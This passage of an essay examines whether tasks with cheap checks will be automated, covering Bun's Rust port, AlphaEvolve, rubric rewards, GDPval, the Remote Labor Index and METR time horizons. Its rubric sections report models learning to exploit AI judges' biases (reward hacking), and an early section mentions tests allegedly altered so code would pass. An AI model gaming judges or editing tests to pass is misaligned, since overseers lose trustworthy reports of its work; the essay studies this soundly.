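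Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a more serious complaint, that someone altered some of the tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out edits. There can be good reasons for an edit. One test expected Bun to stop with an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version needs less memory for this, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Someone would have to read the edits to know whether they were all of this kind.

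The eleven days also ended well before most users got the program. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and the stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out 98 days later, on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, lists missed release dates starting with 7 July and notes that the project had over 5,000 open pull requests. The port wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the release also contained many new features and over 2,900 fixes since version 1.3. In October the team published *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), which fixed another 166 issues, some of which may be older than the port. Even so, getting from the first line of Rust to a stable release took about ten times as long as passing the tests.

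Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the port that Bun could probably be in any language within "a week or two" and that projects are no longer locked into a programming language. This is plausible for Bun. The October release includes a second port, of a program that checks TypeScript code for errors, and this port passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. Porting is riskier for many other projects because their tests call the program's internal functions and would also need translating, so the same misunderstanding could enter both the program and its tests.

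### Four conditions

The scheduler and the port have four things in common.

| Condition | Google's scheduler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| The score covers what the owner wants | More usable capacity, with unsuitable machines already ruled out | The same behaviour as before, in a language that prevents many memory faults |
| The tests resemble real use | Recent workloads from Google's own machines | Tests that the team already used for every change |
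| Many people or machines depend on the program | All of Google's data centres | Over 22 million downloads a month |
| The owner can put the result into service | Google controls the machines | The team publishes new versions to existing users |

Writing a score that covers what the owner wants can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. The same score can also suit one owner and mislead another. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the previous best of 49. The score measured what a mathematician studying the minimum number of multiplications wants to know, but an engineer wants a shorter running time, which also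 depends on additions and on moving data in and out of memory.

Tests can also cover too little of a program's real use, as the filename bug in Bun shows. AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of a Gemini-era model by 32% by editing compiler-generated code. During the search, Google compared the new code with the old on random inputs. Google then had experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input. Their time counts toward R, the cost of review, and Google evidently thought it worth spending on code that runs on so many machines.

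Paying to make a program faster isn't worthwhile if the program is rarely run. Suppose a search costs $10,000, an hour on a machine costs $2, and the result is a kernel that is 23% faster. If the kernel runs for a million hours a year, it saves about 187,000 hours, worth $374,000. If it runs for a thousand hours a year, it saves $374, and recovering the cost of the search would take 27 years. The score is 23% in both cases. AlphaEvolve improved the routes of FM Logistic, a Google customer, by 10.4%, far more than the scheduler's 0.7%, but at a much smaller scale. It saved over 15,000 kilometres a year, which implies routes of about 144,000 kilometres in total, roughly what one or two long-distance lorries drive in a year.

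Engineers can make a speed-up more likely to be useful by first finding out which computations people use. *Waypoint* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to find fast rules for matrix multiplication, and began by collecting the matrix shapes that language models use when they answer requests. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is a harder case. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) tries to speed it up, but this kind of encryption is so slow that few services use it, so a faster kernel saves little today. If slowness is what limits its use, a large enough speed-up could create enough demand to justify the work, but benchmarks can't show in advance whether this will happen.

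Finally, an owner can deploy a result and gain nothing because the improvement would have happened anyway. AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit in a TPU by removing unnecessary bits, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the change was correct and included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues add that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip was therefore probably no better, even though the check, the target and the deployment were all sound.

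### How much work meets these conditions

Nobody appears to have estimated how much work meets all four conditions. The closest thing to an estimate is a comparison in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of systems that use language models to improve how computing centres run. Several of these systems score their candidate solutions in simulators or similar tools, but only AlphaEvolve's solution is reported to have gone into production. Most of the others are research projects whose developers may never have tried to deploy them, so the comparison is better evidence of how early the field is than of how large it could become.

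Google's guidance suggests that passing the check is the value for only a fairly narrow class of tasks. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that the starting code should already work correctly and need only optimising against measures the user specifies. Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs experiments by hand. Most work on a new product fails at least one of these requirements, because no correct version exists yet. Ports like Bun's widen the class to old programs with good tests. There are many such programs, but nobody has counted how many have tests that would work in another language.

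An index that rates tasks, like Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's, would not settle the question, because two of the four conditions depend on who owns the program and how much it runs. The class could also be a small share of tasks but a large share of money. A 0.7% saving is worth $70 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion on computing, and $7,000 to one that spends $1 million. The companies with the most to gain from such work are therefore a few very large users of computing, including those that develop AI.

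## Replacing the test with a judge of quality or importance

Many of the failures in the earlier sections involved qualities that no test measured, such as whether a patch suits a project or whether a theorem interests anyone. People who forecast automation from verifiability can reply that developers will turn judgements of these qualities into checks too. One language model can score a piece of work, and another can train against the scores as it would against a test suite. If the scores are good, training could raise I (the match with what was intended) and perhaps W (the worth of a solution), while ordinary tests mostly raise S (correctness).

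### Turning a marking scheme into a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, like the marking scheme for an exam essay. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small language model on medical and science questions. Each question has its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A criterion has a weight w of 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it concerns avoiding a known pitfall. A second model, the judge, reads an answer and sets c to 1 for each criterion that the answer meets and to 0 for the others. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

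r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The training algorithm then compares the rewards for 16 answers to the same question, as it does in mathematics. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the answer key, the reward is 1 or 0, so Gunjal and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a special case of their method.

Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 1.0 for mentioning a possible heart attack, 1.0 for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 0.7 for asking about medicines, 0.3 for plain language and 0.9 for making no false claims, a total of 3.9. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. A doctor would probably fail it, but in a weighted sum the minor criteria make up for much of a serious omission. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when they gave the judge the whole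 list and asked for one mark from 1 to 10.

Ideally, experts would write the criteria, but expert-written rubrics are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues mostly had a language model write them from a reference answer. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model trained on the judge's mark alone, without any rubric, scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics written by people raised the score to 34.8%, and training with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers gave 32.0%.

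In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and marked the HealthBench answers, so a trained model that had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would have kept that advantage in the test. But rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key, by up to 7% in relative terms, so some of the gain is real. Rubrics can also help where answers are already checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which an answer key does not cover.

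### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it to steer the economy. Goodhart's law now refers more generally to a measure that stops tracking its goal when there is pressure to raise it. For example, a school can improve its exam results by drilling pupils on past papers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem for AI judges as an equation:

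J = r + B + ε

J is the judge's score, r is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random error. Training can raise J by raising either r or B. A model can learn to use a bias because it shifts scores in the same direction every time, while random errors tend to cancel out over many answers.

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can mislead. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten facts. Each of the first four facts in an answer adds one point of value for the reader, but every further fact makes the answer harder to use and lowers its value by half a point. Going from two facts to four raises both the score and the value from 2 to 4. Going from four to ten raises the score from 4 to 10 while the value falls from 4 to 1. Someone who tested the rubric only on short answers would conclude that it worked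 well.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found both problems. The researchers trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the credit on criteria the trained model had just begun to meet, according to its judge, was rejected by all three graders.

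With the cheap judge, the share of new credit that all three stronger judges considered undeserved grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The cheap judge typically accepted half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on roughly the right topic. The better judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the cheap judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

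A better judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. On medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 85.8% of the time, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's 78.4% of the time. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. A plausible cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. Useful facts are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead.

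All of these judges are AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. Their panel agrees with human experts on single criteria about as well as the experts agree with one another, but this doesn't show which answers a patient or doctor would prefer overall.

Developers can slow the drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model's target keeps changing. This improved a stronger judge's marks by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it writes when it can see the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the stronger judges' marks, so developers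 could use it to decide when to stop training.

### Asking professionals for a verdict

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people whether work is good enough. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations that people mostly do on a computer, including lawyers, nurses and sales managers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, another professional from the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the time, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better.

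*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on jobs that clients had already paid for. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They judge the work as a whole because the researchers found in early trials that work could meet every item of a detailed rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

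| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, with 220 in the published set | 240 |
| Origin | Written by professionals from their own work | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
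| Best score, November 2026 | – | 41.3% |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The November score, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That article puts the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 21.3%. Scores rose far above 2.5% within about a year, so that figure was not a lasting limit.

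Part of the rise in scores comes from better working conditions. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and had up to one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional programs. Claude Fable 5, which had $150 per project, scored 15.8%. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, now estimates that the best score doubles every three months. At that pace it would pass 80% by February 2027, and it could not double again because the maximum is 100%.

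### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham attribute the difference between 74% and 4% mainly to the length of the tasks and the type of output. Length seems the weaker explanation. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that took people longer, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that success on the Remote Labor Index was the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken freelancers longer. A model may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish hours of coding in minutes.

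The type of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office file, which language models handle well, while most of the freelance projects end in visual or audio work. At launch, 17.6% of the AI submissions for the freelance projects had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Both groups of researchers chose tasks that people are paid to do, yet their results differ, so a single percentage reveals little about "economically valuable work" in general.

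In both benchmarks, someone had already chosen the task and written it down. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what needs doing at work often takes effort. They tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the context. Mazeika and colleagues had the freelancers supply everything needed to finish each project and excluded projects that involved talking to the client. In the formula, W was known in advance because somebody had paid for each freelance job, and a clear brief had settled most of I.

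The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that even a test based on human judgement includes only work that people can judge quickly.

### How well AI judges imitate the professionals

Human verdicts are too slow to use as a training reward. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index takes 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical questions with 16 answers each, or 320,000 answers in a single pass. At 11.4 minutes each, judging them would take one person about 60,800 hours, or 30 years of full-time work.

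The wait also limits how much time AI saves outside training. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert takes 404 minutes for an average task and GPT-5 takes about 4.5. But an expert needs 109 minutes to assess GPT-5's work, and has to do the task personally in the 61% of cases where the work isn't good enough. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast, not 90 times. If GPT-5's work were always good enough, the expert would be 3.6 times as fast by the same calculation, and review would take almost all of the remaining time. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because experts would get quicker at reviewing and could repair many of the rejected answers. It still explains why developers want an automatic judge.

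Patwardhan and colleagues trained a judge of quality that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. These figures don't show how the judge would do on newer models. The Center for AI Safety's experiment is more informative on this. Its judge is an AI agent that opens both pieces of work in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its average acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models.

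| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted 6.25%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%. These disagreements arose even though neither model had trained against the judge. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge and people can disagree. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

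The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human scores. A developer can therefore use such a judge to learn which of two models is better, and that may be enough to improve them. But a company deciding whether to send the work to clients needs the absolute rate, which the judge got wrong by a factor of two to three.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Measuring agreement again would be much more informative now that the best model passes four projects in ten.

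For code, METR's patches would be a demanding test of a judge. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and the judge would have to identify which ones.

### Predicting which research will matter

Judges of quality still assess only work on problems that have already been chosen. Choosing the right problems can matter more than solving twice as many, as in the example of the invented laboratory with 1,000 problems. To help with that choice, a judge would have to predict importance. It would need to learn from examples of important work, and the largest collection is the record of citations between scientific papers.

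*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and year and pick the one with far more citations. This model is then the judge that rewards a second model for proposing research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, train their judge on a research goal and an idea together, so it learns which approach to a given goal attracts citations. To avoid testing the result with the same judge, they compare the new ideas with historical ideas for the same goal, and give more weight to comparisons with well-cited ones. Their trained model's ideas had a higher estimated impact than the starting model's.

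These are only estimates, because citations take years to accumulate and the new ideas have none. For existing papers, *SciImpact* (2026) tests whether models can choose which of two scientific works had more impact, where guessing would be right half the time. Choosing between finished papers is easier than judging an idea, since the abstract usually gives the results.

Citations also miss much of what makes a problem worth solving. Comparing papers only within a field is fair, since biologists cite more papers than mathematicians do, but a judge trained this way can't learn whether one field deserves more attention than another. Engineers who use a result rarely write papers citing it. Problems that nobody worked on have no citations, so a judge trained on citations can't identify which of Erdős's forgotten problems were neglected for good reason.

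This would get worse if thousands of laboratories asked the same judge for promising ideas, because many would receive similar suggestions in fields that were popular when the training papers came out. The tenth paper on a question is usually worth less than the first, even if the judge rates all ten as equally promising.

A developer could also train a judge on experts' preferences, for example by asking mathematicians which of two open problems they would rather see solved. Their answers would reflect reasons that citations miss, such as the hope that a problem will lead to new methods. But there would be far fewer examples, and they would depend on the tastes of whoever answered, just as Bloom's fondness for Sidon sets affected his choice of 68 problems.

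A crude judge could still be useful, because the invented laboratory gained even from a person who could only recognise dull problems. A judge trained on citations can probably recognise many dull problems too. But it would be a poor guide if it systematically rejected the most original problems, which may be the hardest to recognise from past papers.

### Who checks the judge

Somebody chose the question that each of these judges is used to answer, such as whether an answer meets a list of criteria or whether other researchers will cite a paper. A sceptic can always ask whether that was the right question. The developer of a medical rubric might respond by testing whether answers with high marks lead to healthier patients. But someone has to decide which patients to follow, for how long, and how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. This wider check is therefore another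 stated problem that can differ from what people want, just as the rubric did, and the same is true of any still wider check.

This regress argument is correct, but it applies to people as well. A sales manager works towards a revenue target, the directors who set it watch the share price, and shareholders can only guess at the company's future. None of them measures value directly, yet companies still produce useful things, so imperfect measures don't rule out good work. Automation differs in degree, and the important differences are how hard the system optimizes for the measure and how quickly someone corrects it.

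A salesperson may need months to find a loophole in a bonus scheme, but a model in training makes hundreds of thousands of attempts, and each one that exploits a weakness in the judge makes the next more likely to do so. A manager who sees complaints double as sales rise can also change the bonus scheme or speak to the salesperson, and customers can take their money elsewhere. Rubrics, by contrast, are often fixed before training starts, although some researchers now update them during training.

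In practice, the regress stops with someone who bears the loss and can respond to it, such as a client who refuses to pay. Such feedback is hard to automate because it is slow. A test suite returns a result within minutes, a GDPval expert needs almost two hours, and citations take years, so models can practise least against the checks closest to what people want.

Developers could use an AI judge for most verdicts, have human experts judge a sample, and adjust the AI judge whenever the two disagree. The Center for AI Safety's researchers effectively did this once, on four models, but the adjustment no longer held a few model releases later. People would have to keep checking samples as long as the models keep changing.

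## What the gap does to forecasts based on verifiability

A forecast based on verifiability starts from what developers can train AI to do and ends with a prediction about the economy. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Developers can train AI on any task that has a cheap, reliable check.
2. AI trained this way will solve those tasks, wherever a solution exists.
3. Employers will hand over the work that consists of those tasks.
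4. The economy, or AI research itself, will speed up as a result.

The evidence barely weakens the claim about training. A good check takes more work to build than the argument implies, as OpenAI learned from two coding benchmarks, but developers who have one can train against it, and scores then rise. AI then solves many of the tasks, if "solve" means passing the check. GPT-6 Astra has even settled open problems that a mathematician chose partly for their difficulty.

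The prediction about employers uses the word in another sense. An employer hands over work if AI delivers what the employer wanted. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. So the argument works only if passing the check amounts to doing the job.

Wei's fourth property assumes that a check's result closely tracks the quality of the work. But a forecaster needs to find out which tasks have such a check, and Wei's law doesn't identify them.

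Forecasters can't learn this from the record of solved benchmarks either, because hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular. Checkability also affects the tests forecasters use to measure progress, because any task a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the limits of its own measurements. To write a gradable test that doesn't overstate how well models do in practice, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the AI companies build for training, which is hard.

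How much this weakens the forecast depends on the work. The missing premise was true for Google's scheduler, because the score measured almost exactly what the owner wanted. The prediction that everything will speed up is less well supported, because it also requires the rest of the production process to keep pace, and coding agents have increased releases far less than commits.

### The comparison with the 1980s

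Karpathy cites a precedent for inferring that work will be automated from the fact that AI can solve its tasks. He argues that in the 1980s, specifiability was the best predictor of what computers would do to a job. Economists have tested a very similar claim. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They combined the US government's descriptions of occupations with employment data from 1960 to 1998 to study how the mix of tasks changed as computers became cheap.

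Karpathy is right about the direction. Where computers spread, people did less routine clerical and manual work and more non-routine problem-solving and communication. Demand for the work that computers couldn't do grew because cheap calculation made the people who used the results more productive. A forecaster who looked only at specifiable tasks would have predicted the decline in routine work but missed this growth. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimate that the shifts in both kinds of work explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

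Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. Secretaries, for example, came to do less typing and more organising. This is a problem for indexes like Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's, which score an occupation by averaging over the tasks it contains today. If AI takes over a third of those tasks, the employer may fill the freed time with tasks the index didn't include.

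Handing out cash is among the easiest kinds of work to specify and check, but automating it did not quickly reduce the number of bank tellers. Autor's essay *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) reports that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and had tellers spend more time selling. Teller numbers have fallen since, so the machines only postponed the decline, but a forecast of its timing based on verifiability would have been wrong by decades.

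The precedent could make forecasts for AI too optimistic about jobs that can be checked and too pessimistic about jobs that can't. A payroll program followed the same procedure as the clerk it replaced, so its results were right whenever the procedure was. A model trained against a check finds its own way to pass, and sometimes passes without doing the task. The old computers could not do a job that nobody could specify, but a model may be able to do a job that nobody can check. Such a job is hard to practise, but skills can carry over from other training. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave truck driving as an example of work that computers could do little of, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

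### What a time horizon measures

Karpathy's comparison gives no dates. Forecasters who want dates mostly extrapolate METR's time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. They collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from picking the right file in a list, which takes a few seconds, to speeding up a trading program, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the typical time of those who succeeded became the task's length. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

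p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. When β is large, the chance of success falls sharply as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 1 (using natural logarithms), so the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person four hours is roughly one in five.

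A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how long it can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of one and a half to three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

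An employer therefore gains little from work at the 50% horizon unless somebody can cheaply tell the successes from the failures. Kwa and colleagues priced an expert's time at $143.61 an hour and found that over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human price. Suppose a one-hour task costs $14 to run, and an expert needs 15 minutes, or $36, to check the result and an hour to redo a failure. At 50% success, the task costs $122 on average, 15% less than paying the expert to do it. At 80% it costs $79, and at 98% it costs $53. In a note on limitations, METR says that tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to detect need at least 98% success before anyone should automate them. METR adds that a doubled horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, since a model that needs half as many interventions will probably need longer ones.

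### The authors' own list of differences

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and how much it can depend on value judgements. No task involves other agents. Few tasks limit resources such as money or computing power. A single mistake seldom ruins a task, whereas one blunder can lose a chess game. The environment also mostly doesn't change on its own while the agent works.

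The researchers marked their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including these. The average task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than eight. The researchers guessed that writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. Each extra kind lowered success rates by about 8%, compared with what the task's length predicted. If that rate held for messier tasks, a research paper with 12 kinds would have a success rate about 70% lower than its length suggests, so a 50% chance would become roughly 15%. Nobody knows whether it does, because the suite contains no task that messy.

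Models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on the others, though. Among tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is good evidence that messiness lowers success rates without slowing improvement. But a program scored the messy tasks too, so the comparison can't show how fast models improve on tasks that no program can score, which is what matters most here.

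Task length also predicts difficulty only for some kinds of work. According to METR's note, horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly follow the hours involved, but it had no correlation with how often models succeeded, and METR can't explain why.

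### How far a discount moves the date

Suppose models can be used reliably only on tasks up to a quarter as long as their measured horizon. If horizons double every four months and that fraction stays the same, the usable horizon reaches any given length two doublings, or eight months, after the measured horizon does. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of measured to usable horizon.

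| Measured horizon divided by usable horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 7 | 11 months | 20 months |
| 33 | 20 months | 35 months |

A doubling time of seven months roughly matches the trend that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Four months is closer to the recent pace. METR reports in its note that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

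Even a large constant discount delays a forecast only a little, while slower growth delays it much more. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, starting from OpenAI's o1 model. The date would be 0.6 years later if the true horizon were half the measured one, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

The discount can also grow. If the ratio between measured and usable horizons doubles every year while the measured horizon doubles every four months, the usable horizon doubles every six months. It would then take about 44 months to grow from one hour to 167 hours, instead of 30.

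A bottleneck eventually stops growth altogether. A researcher who spends one day choosing a project and 19 days carrying it out completes one project every 20 days. If AI cuts the 19 days to one, the researcher completes a project every two days, ten times as many as before. If AI carries out projects instantly, the researcher completes one a day, and after that only faster or better choosing would help.

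AI's poor judgement about problems need not create such a limit. Suppose each agent picks its own project and only one in ten projects is worth having. A thousand agents would still produce a hundred worthwhile projects, and ten thousand would produce a thousand, so poor choice cuts the output tenfold without capping it. It becomes a limit when a person has to find the good projects, because that person's time doesn't grow with the number of agents. It also becomes a limit if AI runs out of good problems that it can find despite its poor judgement.

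A discussion under a post by Kwa about researchers' productivity at Anthropic suggests a test for a strict limit. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time, and the other half went to work that more code can't replace. Then even if coding took no time, the researcher could at most double the amount of useful code. Developers at the software company where pull requests doubled and also grew longer have more than doubled their output of code. So either the limit isn't strict or part of the extra code was wasted, and the company's records don't show which.

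### Whether the gap is constant, growing or a limit

METR's study of maintainers is the most direct comparison of an automatic check with human judgement on the same work. It found a large gap between the two but provides almost no evidence about whether their trends differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months, which METR calls too wide to take seriously.

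AI has nonetheless improved quickly at work that people judge in at least one large test, the Remote Labor Index, where the best score passed 40% within about a year. That is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on AI's ability to do work that only people can assess, but the index provides complete briefs, so it doesn't test whether AI can decide what to do.

The case for a widening gap comes from data inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI published in September and November 2026, and a similar chart from Google, on how often AI succeeded at tasks that staff gave it. He finds that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33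 times longer for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on staff tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

This is the best evidence available that benchmark horizons overstate what happens at work, but a large part of the 33-fold difference may arise because METR times people who have never seen the codebase, while the staff of an AI company know theirs well. When Kwa and colleagues gave five of METR's own software issues to hired contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same holds at OpenAI, the remaining difference is a factor of about two to seven, or a delay of four to eleven months at a four-month doubling time. The full 33-fold difference still matters for forecasts of how much expert time AI will replace.

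The trend Naam reports in the success rate is less certain than the level. It covers four months, and the tasks may have changed in that time, since people give better models harder and vaguer work. That would hold the success rate down even while the models improved.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for care with these ratios. Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily beyond that. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the maintainers' drop from 50 minutes to 8 falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, as do Naam's 9 and 16 minutes.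 If real tasks behave like METR's, a sevenfold discount in that range may reflect a modest difference in ability, which a better model could close quickly.

### How far to trust the measured trend

All of these estimates use METR's horizons, so errors in METR's trend would carry over to them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the horizons can't support a forecast at all. By his count, METR had only about three human timings per task. He says METR's staff found most of the people they timed through their own networks and paid most of them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. He found that roughly a third of the main task families he could identify have published solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. He also rejects the usual defence that such errors shift every horizon by the same factor. If specialists would finish the long tasks much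 faster but the short ones only slightly faster, the tasks span a narrower range of lengths than METR estimates, and the true doubling time is longer.

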